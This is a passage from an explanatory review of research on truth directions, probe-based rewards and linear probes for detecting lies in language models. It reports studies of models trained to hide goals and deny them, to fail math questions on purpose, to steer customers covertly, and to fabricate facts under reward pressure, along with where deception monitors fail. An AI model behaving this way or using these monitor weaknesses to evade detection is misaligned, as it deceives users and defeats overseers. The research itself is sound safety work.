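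Marks and Tegmark (2023) responded in *The Geometry of Truth* by using simpler statements and larger models. They used templates about city locations, Spanish translations and the sizes of numbers, and trained probes on statements together with their opposites. In LLaMA-2 13B and 70B, probes trained only on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and their "smaller than" versions were more than 95 percent accurate on translations. True and false statements separated in opposite directions for the "larger than" and "smaller than" sets in the 13B model, but in the same direction in the 70B model, which suggests that larger models have a more general signal.

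Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the signal affects the model's response. Their direction was the mean difference, pointing from false statements to true ones. They gave the model a few translations labeled TRUE or FALSE, followed by a new one to label. For false statements, they added the direction to the activations at the end of the statement, and for true ones they subtracted it. They measured the effect as a share of the natural gap:

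effect on false statements = (label score after the edit − label score before) ÷ (label score of true statements − label score of false statements)

The label score is the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE". The effect of an edit is the share of the gap between true and false statements' scores that it closes. If true statements score 0.8, false ones score −0.6, and the edit raises the false ones to 0.5, the effect is 1.1 ÷ 1.4 = 0.79. An effect of 1 means that false statements score as high after the edit as true ones.

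| Source of the direction | False to TRUE, 13B | True to FALSE, 13B | False to TRUE, 70B | True to FALSE, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and their negations, mean difference | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities and their negations, logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Likely and unlikely text, mean difference | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The directions came from statements about cities but also worked on translations, where adding them shifted the model toward TRUE and subtracting them shifted it toward FALSE. However, a direction that only made the model more likely to output TRUE, regardless of the statement, could also pass this test.

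Another possibility is that a truthfulness direction tracks how probable the text is. The direction in the last row came from text with likely and unlikely final words, with no true or false statements, yet it still changed the labels. Truth and text probability have a correlation of 0.95 among the translations, so the intervention can't separate them well. The classification results can, because the correlation is negative on negated statements, and the probes trained on likely text did worse than chance on those statements.

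Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their statements can't separate truth from what people commonly believe, since nearly everyone agrees on which ones are true. Separating the two requires common misconceptions, which are widely believed but false.

### Changing a label and changing an answer

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, used TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that many people answer wrongly because of misconceptions. *HalluLens* (2025) notes that the false answers are frequent in training data. Li and colleagues wanted the model to give the true answer itself, which they assumed it already had internally, whereas Marks and Tegmark's edit changes how the model labels a statement already in the prompt.

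They ran each question with a true or a false answer through LLaMA-7B and trained a probe on every attention head, one of the parallel units that bring in information from other tokens. The best head sorted 83.3 percent of the answers correctly. They then picked the 48 best heads and computed the mean difference between true and false answers in each. While the model wrote its answer, they shifted each head's output along this direction by 15 times the usual spread of its values:

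edited output = output + 15 × standard deviation × direction

Together, the shifts add one fixed vector per layer, so this is a constant edit.

| Model | Truthful answers | Truthful × informative | True answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 31.6% → 49.1% | 30.5% → 43.5% | 25.7% → 25.9% |
| Alpaca | 32.7% → 66.6% | 32.5% → 65.1% | 27.8% → 31.9% |
| Vicuna | 55.6% → 88.6% | 51.5% → 74.0% | 33.3% → 38.9% |

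(Alpaca and Vicuna are versions of LLaMA trained to follow instructions.)

The second column matters because "I have no comment" counts as truthful, and how often the model gave that answer depended on the strength of the edit. Dividing the second column by the first gives the share of answers that were informative. Vicuna's share fell from about 93 to 84 percent. Alpaca's hardly changed, so abstaining more often can't explain its gain.

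The last column shows how often the model gave a true answer a higher probability than the false ones. That rate rose by 6 points or less, while the rate of truthful answers rose by 17 to 34 points. If the edit mainly brought out beliefs the model already had, the ranking would probably have changed more. Ranking is a strict test because it depends on the probability of particular wordings, but the difference suggests that much of the gain came from a more cautious or skeptical way of answering. Li and colleagues did not sort the questions by whether the model had already learned the answer, which would have helped test this explanation.

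On TruthfulQA, the popular answer is usually false, so a direction fitted to it could track disagreement with popular beliefs instead of truth. Editing along such a direction should lower accuracy on ordinary questions. But the same edit raised LLaMA's accuracy from 46.6 to 51.3 percent on Natural Questions, from 89.6 to 91.1 percent on TriviaQA, and from 35.7 to 40.2 percent on MMLU, a set of exam questions. These gains are small, but they are evidence that the direction doesn't only track disagreement with popular beliefs.

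The choice of direction also mattered. In a separate comparison on LLaMA-7B, the combined score rose from 30.5 percent to 42.3 percent with the mean difference, 33.4 percent with the direction from contrast-consistent search, and 31.2 percent with a random direction.

### Do truth directions transfer?

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, show that whether a truth probe works on negated statements depends on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect on new statements of that kind from layer 4 on. In layers 4 to 10, its AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, meaning it almost always ranked false statements above true ones. In the middle layers, it transferred well to negated statements.

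At layer 7, a direction that reverses its meaning when "not" appears accounted for about 38 percent of the variation related to truth, compared with 10 percent for a direction that doesn't reverse. At layer 12, each accounted for about a third, and in later layers the second accounted for more than the first. The early signal may reflect how closely words such as "Paris" and "France" are associated, an explanation Marks and Tegmark had suggested for similar reversals.

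This doesn't fully explain Levinstein and Herrmann's failures, because they read the last layers of their model. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), which tests models from Llama-2-7B to Llama-3.1-70B, suggests that whether a probe transfers to negated statements depends more on the model than on the probe. Poulis and colleagues report that the paper found strong transfer across simple logical changes but weaker transfer to trivia and exam questions.

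Poulis and colleagues found that probes trained on simple facts also transferred poorly to statements that take several steps to judge, such as (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 or a claim about how many cities in a list are in a given country. The truth of these statements became readable only in later layers. Asking the model to judge correctness changed the truthfulness directions and could improve transfer between factual tasks.

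*Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) reports that truth directions found on single statements transfer well to short conversations that end with a lie, but less well when the lie comes earlier. Adding a fixed closing phrase prompting the model to think about truth and lies improved the results considerably. An engineer who plans to read or edit a direction during a long conversation should therefore test it at the positions where it will be used.

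### Truth and the speaker's belief

Von Klinski and colleagues tested probes on larger models playing characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They placed true and false answers after the same character description, so the description couldn't reveal which was which. Each further test set truth against one other property that the probes might track. In one, a character named Nora privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13. In another, the instruction is to give 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the supplied answers are "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows it.

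| Probe on Llama 3.3 70B (AUROC) | Answers under a character description | Truth against a character's private belief | Truth against following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on plain statements | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| Same statements in chat format | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Chat format, plus true answers that break instructions | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first two probes were trained on Marks and Tegmark's statements about cities and translations. They did not simply follow the character's belief, which would have given an AUROC near 0 in the middle column. But when truth conflicted with instructions, they almost always gave a higher score to the wrong answer that followed the instructions. The last probe's perfect score on these conflicts is unsurprising because its training data included similar ones. Its AUROC of 0.98 on the characters' answers is better evidence that it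 tracks something close to truth.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) supports the view that models represent truth separately from what people believe. A probe that distinguished falsehoods people believed in a past era from other falsehoods had a direction nearly perpendicular to the truth direction. The paper cautions that its truth probe may track likelihood or coherence.

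A truthfulness probe can score below chance even when the model still represents the truth. If every training prompt calls for the true answer, the probe may learn to detect the requested answer instead of the true one, and its readings will then reverse on prompts that call for a false answer. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) therefore recommends training on both kinds of prompt and applying the same direction to all of them.

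None of these tests separates truth from the model's belief. Von Klinski and colleagues removed every question on which the model's default answer was wrong, because they were testing whether probes can recover what a model knows while it plays a character. The remaining questions can't show what a probe does when the model is wrong.

### Errors in the training data and newer facts

*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) applies truth probes to models' own answers and argues that the probes track what a model believes, which can differ from the truth. The probe readings helped predict whether a model would retract a wrong answer. This is consistent with the readings being low for errors the model recognizes and high for errors it doesn't.

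One account of how truth directions arise leads to the same expectation. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a very small model on text that grouped true statements together and false statements together. The model first memorized individual facts and later learned to separate true from false, which helped it predict what came next. If truth directions arise this way, an error that appears mostly in otherwise accurate text should end up on the true side.

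For a direct test, an experimenter can put the error into the training data. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes how, using 40,000 generated documents of about 500 tokens each. One set presents Kansas voters as having accepted an abortion ban that they in fact rejected. The experimenter would then:

1. Fit the truth direction on ordinary statements in the original model, and leave it unchanged.
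2. Train one copy of the model on documents containing a false fact and another on documents containing a true fact that the model didn't know.
3. Ask each copy about its fact in several indirect ways, to check that it has adopted the fact and isn't just repeating the documents.
4. Score the facts along the direction before and after training.

If the false fact moves to the true side as far as the true one does, the direction tracks belief. The true fact is needed as a control because a probe might detect that a statement came from generated documents. *Believe It or Not* (2025) includes such facts in its probe training for this reason. Training a model separately on every fact is slow, but *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a single training run that teaches a model to treat new false facts in its prompt much like facts it has learned. This approach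 matches the slower method on some evaluations and does worse on others.

No direction can track a change in the facts that happens after the training data was collected, unless the prompt includes that change. This follows without an experiment, because a model's activations depend only on its weights and its prompt. If a minister leaves office after training, "She is the minister" gets the same score the day before she leaves and the day after, although it has become false.

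The model may also have no belief about a recent event, but a two-class probe still labels a statement about it true or false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, propose a probe with more than two classes.

### When the prompt contains the evidence

A model can check a summary against an article without knowing whether the article is true. *A Single Direction of Truth* (O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues, 2025) studies contextual hallucinations, which are statements that a supplied text contradicts or doesn't support. An observer model reads the source text followed by a sentence that another model wrote. A linear probe then reads the observer's activation at the final full stop and predicts whether the source supports the sentence.

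With Gemma 2 models as observers, the probe was tested on spotting details that a language model had added to news summaries. It reached an F1 score of 0.99 on one set of summaries and 0.97 on another, and transferred between the two with little loss. It was only moderately good at spotting contradictions that require reasoning. On stories whose last sentence contradicts something earlier, such as a bald character going for a haircut, it scored 0.75, or 0.84 with the largest observer. The examples came in pairs, one supported and one not, so flagging every sentence would score about 0.67.

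O'Neill and colleagues also report that adding or removing the direction in the model that writes the text changes how often that model hallucinates. An edit is more promising here than when a model answers from memory, because the correct information is in the prompt and the edit only has to make the model rely on it more.

The direction tracks whether the source supports an answer, which is different from whether the answer is true. Huang gives the example of a passage that names the previous holder of an office. An answer that repeats the name is faithful to the passage but out of date, while the new holder's name is correct but unsupported. An edit toward "supported" would favor the outdated name. With an up-to-date passage, the same edit would favor the correct one.

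### What an edit can do about a false belief

Some false answers contradict what the model represents as true, as when it plays a character or repeats a misconception that it would reject under neutral instructions. An edit along a truth direction may correct these answers, because the model already represents the right one. In other cases, described earlier, the model's activations rank the right answer higher even though the model never outputs it.

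Suppose a direction tracks what the model believes, and that true statements score about 2, falsehoods the model recognizes score about −2, and a falsehood it believes scores 1.8. A gate that edits only statements scoring below 0 would miss the believed falsehood, and a constant edit toward "true" would push its score further in the wrong direction. Subtracting 4 from every score would make the model label it false, but the model would also label the true statements false. If 50 of the 1,000 statements a model believes are false, that edit would correct 50 labels and make 950 correct ones wrong.

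Pushing the model toward abstention doesn't help much either if it is confident, as Sadeghi and Becker's experiment showed. A constant edit might still correct a few confident wrong answers, as random vectors sometimes did, but it would do so by disturbing the computation, not because the direction had detected the error.

To correct the belief, a person or source outside the model has to supply the right answer, either in the prompt or through further training. The prompt can include a recent passage that names the current minister, and the document method that implants false facts can also implant true ones.

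## Training a model on its own detector

An edit to the activations works only while it is being applied. Training changes the model's weights, so it can change how the model answers even when no detector is running. The training reward largely determines whether training can also reduce errors that the detector misses.

In reinforcement learning, a model produces several outputs for the same prompt, a reward function scores them, and a weight update makes the higher-scoring outputs more likely. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, computed the reward with probes. They used this method to reduce hallucinations in Gemma-3-12B-IT, a 12-billion-parameter chat model from Google.

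### How probes score a correction

The method has five steps:

1. Gemma answers about 20,000 questions on subjects such as biography, medicine and law. Its answers are long, with about 65 factual claims each.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model, picks out the claims and checks them by web search. It checked about 5 million claims, found support for 65 percent, labeled 23 percent unsupported and could not settle the rest. The researchers count the unsupported claims as hallucinations.
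3. One probe learns to find claims in Gemma's text. Another learns to predict Gemini's label from Gemma's activations, and reached an AUROC of 0.94 on answers it had not been trained on.
4. Reinforcement learning begins, and Gemma writes new answers. When the second probe gives a claim a probability of at least 0.7 of being false, Gemma gets the claim back in a separate prompt and chooses whether to maintain, retract or correct it.
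5. Two further probes score the result, one for retractions and one for corrections. They read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the new text. The frozen copy also rates whether the text is readable and specific.

In one answer, the trained model credited Babe Ruth with 12 World Series titles, then corrected the number to 7. A retraction withdraws a claim without replacing it, as when the model says it doesn't know the names of someone's parents.

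Retracting is easier to learn than correcting, so the researchers gave good corrections a higher reward. Maintaining a claim earned no reward, even when the claim was true and the probe had flagged it by mistake. Gemma kept about 37 percent of such claims before training and almost none afterwards.

### What makes up the 58 percent

On 999 test questions, the full system reduced hallucinations by 58 percent, but this result requires the probes to keep running after training. The probes flag claims while the model writes. For each flagged claim, the model writes 32 candidate corrections or retractions, and the reward probes help choose one. The program inserts it into the answer before the model continues.

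The results for the individual runs show how many false claims the probe flagged and how many it missed:

| False claims per answer | Flagged | Missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10.9 | 6.6 | 17.5 |
| Original model, corrections inserted | 8.0 | 5.0 | 13.0 |
| Trained model | 9.6 | 6.2 | 15.8 |
| Trained model, corrections inserted | 5.4 | 4.2 | 9.6 |

(Averages of three runs. "Corrections" includes retractions. The last row uses the best of 32 candidates.)

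The trained model alone accounts for 10 percentage points of the reduction, lowering the number of false claims per answer from 17.5 to 15.8. Inserting corrections accounts for another 35 points, lowering the number to 9.6, because the model then makes fewer false claims in the rest of the answer. The last 13 points come from changes to the flagged claims. Per answer, the model corrected 1.2 false claims and retracted 1.9, but it also made 0.9 true claims false after the probe flagged them by mistake, leaving 9.6 − 3.1 + 0.9 = 7.4 false claims.

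Choosing the best of 32 candidates adds very little. With a single candidate, the reduction was 56.6 percent. Training matters more, since the original model achieved a reduction of about 31 percent with the same probes and inserted corrections.

Only the 10 points remain when the probes are switched off. They are a side effect, because the reward applied only to corrections and retractions, not to the original answers. The model made almost as many claims per answer as before (63.4 compared with 63.6), so saying less does not explain the 10 points. Its largest drop on ten standard benchmarks was 2 points.

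Training the model to imitate labeled corrections and retractions, without reinforcement learning, did not produce this side effect. In a single run, the number of false claims in the model's original answers stayed the same, and the full system reduced hallucinations by 39 percent.

### The claims the probe missed

In the answers with inserted corrections, the probe's recall was 56 percent and its precision 85 percent. Of every 100 false claims, the trained model corrected about 12 and retracted about 20. It failed to resolve another 24 that the probe had flagged, and the probe missed the remaining 44. The paper's measures count all missed claims together, so they don't show whether most of them are errors the model makes confidently, as the experiments on relatives and birth dates would suggest.

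The false claims that the probe missed still became less common. Training alone reduced them by 7 percent, and by at least 5 percent in each of the three runs, while it reduced flagged claims by 12 percent. Inserting corrections into the original model's answers reduced both kinds by about a quarter. The system can therefore prevent false claims that the probe misses, although it can repair only those the probe flags.

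Goodfire's summary of *Features as Rewards* gives two explanations for the effect of inserted corrections. Correcting an early error can prevent later claims that would have relied on it, and seeing corrections in its own answer may make the model more careful in general. An experimenter could test the second explanation by correcting only minor errors that nothing later in the answer depends on.

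This is some of the best evidence so far that acting on recognized errors can prevent others. But the probe may have responded weakly to many of the claims it missed. Sorting those claims by probe score, as suggested earlier for code, would show whether the benefit extends to errors that leave no trace in the activations.

Inserted corrections can also make an answer worse. When the trained model was asked about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real court case, it first corrected a detail and later wrote that it knew of no such case. It then kept discussing the case and retracting what it had written. About 3 percent of answers went wrong in a similar way.

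### Where outside information enters

Gemini's labels are this method's only source of information from outside Gemma. Gemini graded the 5 million claims and about 660,000 corrections and retractions, and the researchers trained the probes on these grades. Gemini is not used during reinforcement learning, so at that stage outside information can affect the reward only through the probes.

The probes filter this information twice. A false claim that scores below 0.7 never becomes a training example. If the claim scores high enough, the reward depends on what the frozen model's activations reveal about the correction. Suppose Gemma had wrongly learned that Ruth won eight titles. A correction from 12 to 8 might then score as well as the right one, and training would reinforce the false number, even though a web search would show it was wrong.

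This filter is looser than it may seem, because a probe trained on millions of labels can learn that detailed citations are often invented and give them a low score even if nothing in the activations marks a particular citation as false. The AUROC of 0.94 may partly reflect such patterns, much as a name's popularity helped the probes of Cheang and colleagues.

The frozen model's activations can also contain information missing from its written output. Prasad and colleagues had the original Gemma produce 256 candidates for each flagged claim. Choosing among them with the probes resolved 34 percent of the false claims, while choosing with Gemma's written ratings resolved 22 percent. In an earlier version of the project, they used Gemma's written ratings as the training reward, and the model hallucinated more. The probes could therefore teach the model to use information it had but did not express,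 which fits the hidden knowledge that Gekhman and colleagues measured.

The training could not supply facts that Gemma lacked. The trained model corrected 17 percent of the flagged false claims in a single attempt, up from 4 percent before training, and retracted 36 percent, up from 13 percent. In many of the improved cases, then, the model admitted that it did not know the answer.

### Rewards checked outside the model

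The main advantage of an external reward, such as a unit test or a fact-check, is that it can penalize errors the model never recognized. Its main disadvantage is cost. Prasad and colleagues estimate that web searches for 300 training steps would have cost at least $344,064, while the probe-based reward cost about $3,818.

Penalizing an error the model doesn't recognize doesn't guarantee that it learns to avoid similar ones. If its activations don't distinguish the error from correct answers, it can't learn to abstain only when it is wrong. Refusal training on associated hallucinations made Llama refuse correct answers about as often as it refused the hallucinations. An external reward can still teach the model a particular fact if the right answer appears among its samples. It can also reinforce habits that prevent many kinds of errors, such as checking a calculation. But like a reward from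 a probe, it only scores what the model has written.

The reward formula matters too. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes a reward based on the share of an answer's claims that evidence supports, plus terms for detail and relevance that keep the model from simply writing very short answers. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report on a medical model, warns that a plain penalty on the share of false claims is easy to exploit in long answers. For example, if 5 of an answer's 20 claims are false, adding 30 trivial truths lowers the error rate from 25 percent to 10 percent without removing any errors. Baichuan-M3's developers therefore made the weight of the penalty depend on how well the answer performs the medical task. Even if every claim is checked accurately, the score doesn't account for what a full answer should have included but didn't, as *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) points out.

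Tests have a gap of their own, since they can prove that a program is faulty but not that it is correct. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied what happens when a reward pays for a verdict that nobody has checked. A model reads a program and answers either "correct", or "buggy" with an input on which the program fails. The reward always pays an amount b for "correct", even if the program has a bug, as though every test had missed it. It pays r for "buggy" only if the input really does expose a bug. If the model finds such an input in a share p of its attempts, then on a faulty program:

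average payment for reporting the bug = p × r

payment for calling the program correct = b

Before reinforcement learning, one of the code models succeeded in 73.5 percent of its attempts. With r and b both equal to 1, reporting a bug earns an average reward of 0.735 and calling the program correct earns 1, so training favors the false verdict. Raising r to 1.5 increases the average reward for reporting the bug to about 1.10. In all the experiments, which also covered logic puzzles and school mathematics, no run that started with p × r above b ended with the model nearly always giving the unchecked answer. Setting the reward for "buggy" too high caused the opposite error. When p × r was three times b, two code models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

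On one of the logic tasks, a linear probe fitted before training could still recover the correct verdict after the model had stopped giving it. The external reward had changed the model's response without removing its recognition. A reward from a probe might have worked better here, because the model recognized the errors that the external check missed.

The two kinds of reward can therefore be combined. Prasad and colleagues suggest using a probe for most claims and a more expensive check when the probe's confidence is low. That would save money, but it would miss false claims that the probe scores as true with high confidence. To find those, an engineer would also have to check a random sample of the claims the probe did not flag and include the results in the reward.

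### What freezing the original model protects

Like a falling detector reading after an edit, a rising reward can mislead, because training may change the signal instead of the behavior.

Running the reward probes on the activations of a frozen copy of the original model blocks one way for this to happen. The copy receives only the trained model's text, so the trained model can't earn a higher reward by changing its own activations unless its text changes too.

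But the text can still mislead the probes. If some wording makes false corrections score well, training will favor that wording. The reward probes do make such mistakes. For example, one failed correction in the paper scored 0.785 out of 1. The final evaluation therefore relied on Gemini's web searches instead of the probes' scores. Gemini had also produced the training labels, so systematic errors in its fact-checking could affect both the labels and the evaluation, although the researchers checked more than 500 examples by hand.

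Freezing the copy also doesn't guarantee that probes will keep working on the trained model, whose activations can still change as a side effect of training. In this experiment, they changed little. The classification probe's recall was 62 percent on the original model and 61 percent on the trained one, and the reward probes chose corrections equally well from either model's activations. Prasad and colleagues trained for only 360 steps and caution that longer training might change this. In *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training* (2026), Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, lists a related open question: whether researchers can still fit a new probe to a model trained against a frozen probe.

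An independent experiment had much less success with a probe. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to write short biographies. The reward depended on the number of facts as well as their accuracy, and the model learned to invent details. Adding a probe to discourage this had no effect at first and only a slight effect after the researchers improved the design. The probe detected 68 percent of fabrications in its own training data but only about 30 percent of those that emerged as the biography model trained. A separate, stronger language model that judged the text eliminated the increase in fabrication, but only after similar improvements.

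This experiment is not a replication of Goodfire's, because the probe read the model being trained instead of a frozen copy, it had learned from a different kind of data, and the reward itself encouraged fabrication. Recall could have fallen because the activations changed or because the model fabricated in new ways, and reading a frozen copy would help only with the first. Either way, the recall measured before training would have greatly overstated the share of new errors the probe could penalize.

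## Deciding whether a safety measure may rely on latent knowledge

A developer may want a model to stop lying, to stop writing code that harms people, or to behave the same in tests as in real use. Signals inside the model differ in how useful they are for these goals, because only some of them concern the model's own state.

### Properties of the model and properties of the world

To lie is to state something one believes to be false. If an agent believes that a meeting starts at three and tells the user that it starts at two, it has lied, even if someone has since moved the meeting to two. Recognition is part of lying, because a speaker who doesn't believe the statement is false isn't lying. An agent that lies therefore always has a belief for a probe to detect, although a particular probe may fail to detect it.

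A security flaw is a property of the code, and an attacker can use it whether or not the agent noticed it. A side effect can also do harm without the agent noticing it. For example, an agent that deletes old files may destroy another team's only backup when it has no information that the backup exists. Its activations may then be the same as if nobody needed the files.

An edit to a model's awareness of being tested only needs to change what the model recognizes. The edit can make the model treat a test as real use, and it succeeds if the model then behaves as it would in real use. The situation is still a test, with no real customer or money involved.

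| Safety target | What settles whether it is present | What a perfect reading of the model's beliefs would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| A lie | The statement and the model's belief | Every lie |
| Awareness of being tested | The model's belief about its situation | All of it |
| A sincere mistake | The facts | Nothing wrong |
| A harmful side effect | What happens to people and systems | Only the effects the model foresaw |
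| A security flaw | Whether an attack works | Only the flaws the model noticed |

### The diamond in the vault

No method can yet read a model's beliefs perfectly. The nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC) described the main obstacle in a 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge. The report's example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's cameras will show after a series of actions. The system then chooses the actions whose forecast looks best to people.

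Some actions would let a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The video would look fine. To forecast that video correctly, the predictor may have had to represent the theft and the picture, so it may hold information that people watching the video lack.

The developers therefore train a reporter, which reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" They can supply correct answers only for cases they can judge. At least two different reporters fit those answers:

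| | Diamond visibly safe | Thief visible on camera | Diamond stolen, picture in front of camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporter that gives what the predictor knows | Yes | No | No |
| Reporter that gives what a human would conclude | Yes | No | Yes |

Mistakes in the labels make this problem worse. If people label 1,000 videos and tampering fools them in 10, the second reporter matches all 1,000 labels and the first matches only 990, so training would favor the wrong reporter. ARC describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

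Neither reporter helps if the predictor did not detect the theft. The problem is to extract information the model already contains, so even a complete solution would not reveal what the model failed to detect.

### Models that answer wrongly for Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) created a small version of this problem in which they knew the truth. They trained eight open models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, separately on each of 12 sets of yes-or-no questions, which gave 96 models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the name "Alice" was in the prompt and to make a particular systematic error when "Bob" was. In the addition set, a model given "Bob" should accept a result only if its first digit is one too high, so it should call 23 + 14 = 47 true and 23 + 14 = 37 false.

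The researchers then trained linear probes only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. As in the vault, correct labels were available only for easy cases in which the model answered truthfully. In those cases, a probe could learn either what is true or what the model is about to answer, and only Bob's questions would show which. They scored each probe by the share of a performance gap that it closed:

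gap recovered = (probe's AUROC − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

Probes trained to predict Bob's wrong answers set the floor at 0.53, and probes trained on correct labels for Alice's questions set the ceiling at 0.87. The best method reached 0.79, recovering about 75 percent of the gap between them. It recovered 89 percent when the test questions were no harder than the training questions.

Probes in the middle layers usually still predicted the true answers to Bob's questions, while those in later layers sometimes predicted Bob's answers instead. The contrast-consistent search of Burns and colleagues recovered 54 percent of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions but only 15 percent when trained on all the questions, even though its main advantage should have been that it can learn from questions without labels.

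Mallen and colleagues also tried to flag untrustworthy answers without working out the right ones. They recorded the usual pattern of probe readings across layers on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far each new case deviated from it. This separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of up to 0.95. The method worked less well on question sets where the models had barely learned Bob's errors, which suggests that it wasn't just detecting the change of name.

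These results are good evidence that a model can keep representing a truth it has learned to contradict. But the experiment made this likely, because the training taught the model the correct answers for Alice as well as Bob's errors. A model that had learned only the errors would have had less need to represent the truth. The experiment also tests whether a probe follows the model's own answer, whereas ARC's problem concerns a reporter that follows the conclusion of a person misled by the evidence.

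Mallen and colleagues suggest using the method on a model that has learned insecure habits from poor code. A classifier trained on code that people can check might then detect flaws in more difficult code. They did not test this, and it could work only for flaws that the model represents as flaws.

### Linear probes for deception

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on the activations of a 70-billion-parameter model instructed to be honest or deceptive about simple facts. They reported that the probe caught at least 96 percent of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1 percent of ordinary chat responses.

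*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) reports that the released code mistakenly set the cutoff using the scores of individual tokens instead of each response's average score. With the cutoff corrected, recall on a set of role-playing scenarios fell from 96 to 73.2 percent, so the original cutoff must have flagged more than the intended 1 percent of ordinary responses. The correction did not make the probe worse at ranking responses, but a recall figure means little if the false-alarm rate reported with it is wrong.

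Labeling examples is a harder problem. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. In one widely used test, the prompt makes the model a secret service agent whom the president asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but it also described its own posture and steady voice, as if it were writing a story. The denial may therefore have been a line written for a character, which wouldn't count as strategic deception.

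Prompts can also change what a model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to make Gemini drop that identity. They think the prompt had changed its belief, in which case "I am Qwen" was not a lie. Training can also make it unclear whether a wrong answer is a lie. A model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice may be following a learned reflex, with no aim of misleading anyone.

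A common remedy is to look for statements the model knows to be false, whatever its intention. Smith and colleagues consider this promising but point out that it still requires knowing what the model believes. They also don't expect such a detector to catch sincere mistakes, such as wrong answers about events after the model's training.

### Tests that try to establish belief

Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to have a hidden behavior and deny it, such as deliberately failing math questions asked in English. They kept only responses in which the model's written reasoning showed knowledge of the behavior. They also checked whether the belief affected new tasks. For example, a model trained to believe the user is a woman should choose feminine forms when translating the user's sentence into French. The two base models used the intended gender in 60 and 78 percent of such cases.

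Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on lies that a prompt had encouraged, but only 0.52 on the trained lies, barely better than guessing. A probe that read the model's answer to "did you lie?" fell from 0.81 to 0.65. The first probe still had an AUROC of 0.75 on the trained lies, so it tended to score lies above honest answers even though its cutoff had become nearly useless. A language model that read the written reasoning did best, at 0.82, but the researchers had selected cases in which that reasoning revealed the belief.

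Later probes did better on models from the same collection. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained theirs on 152,980 labeled conversations and combined readings from several layers. They count a statement as a knowing falsehood if one of the following establishes that the model believes the opposite:

- the conversation contains clear evidence, such as the result of a tool the model has used;
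- the model gives the opposite answer once the researchers remove the pressure to lie;
- the model could not have done well in training without learning the belief.

Nearly all of the training examples relied on evidence in the conversation, so that the same label would apply to any competent model. The researchers then tested the probes on eight models that denied a hidden goal. The AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two others, and 0.63 for the model that deliberately failed math questions. The median was 0.908. Asking each model whether it had been truthful and comparing its probabilities for "yes" and "no" gave a median of 0.913. The probes were therefore much better than chance but no better than this method, which doesn't require access to activations.

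Probes had a clearer advantage in monitoring agents. In the SHADE-Arena benchmark, an agent works on an ordinary task and sometimes also has instructions to pursue a hidden one. A language model labeled each step the agent took. Steps before the agent began the hidden task counted as innocent, which makes it harder for a probe to do well just by noticing the secret instructions. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's visible actions.

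A probe's results can depend heavily on the situation. The researchers trained one of the models with hidden goals to steer business customers toward a fictional company, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so. With customers on the free tier, the model behaved as it had before training. The probe flagged 94 percent of the model's denials to business customers, with a false-alarm rate of 2 percent. It flagged only 2 percent of the same denials when they were given to free customers. The researchers suggest that the model doesn't believe it has the goal while serving free customers.

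On that interpretation, the probe was right not to flag those denials. But a developer who tested the model only as a free customer could have concluded that it had no hidden goal, even though the model would still have misled businesses. Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that their probes "can only be as accurate as the model's own belief."

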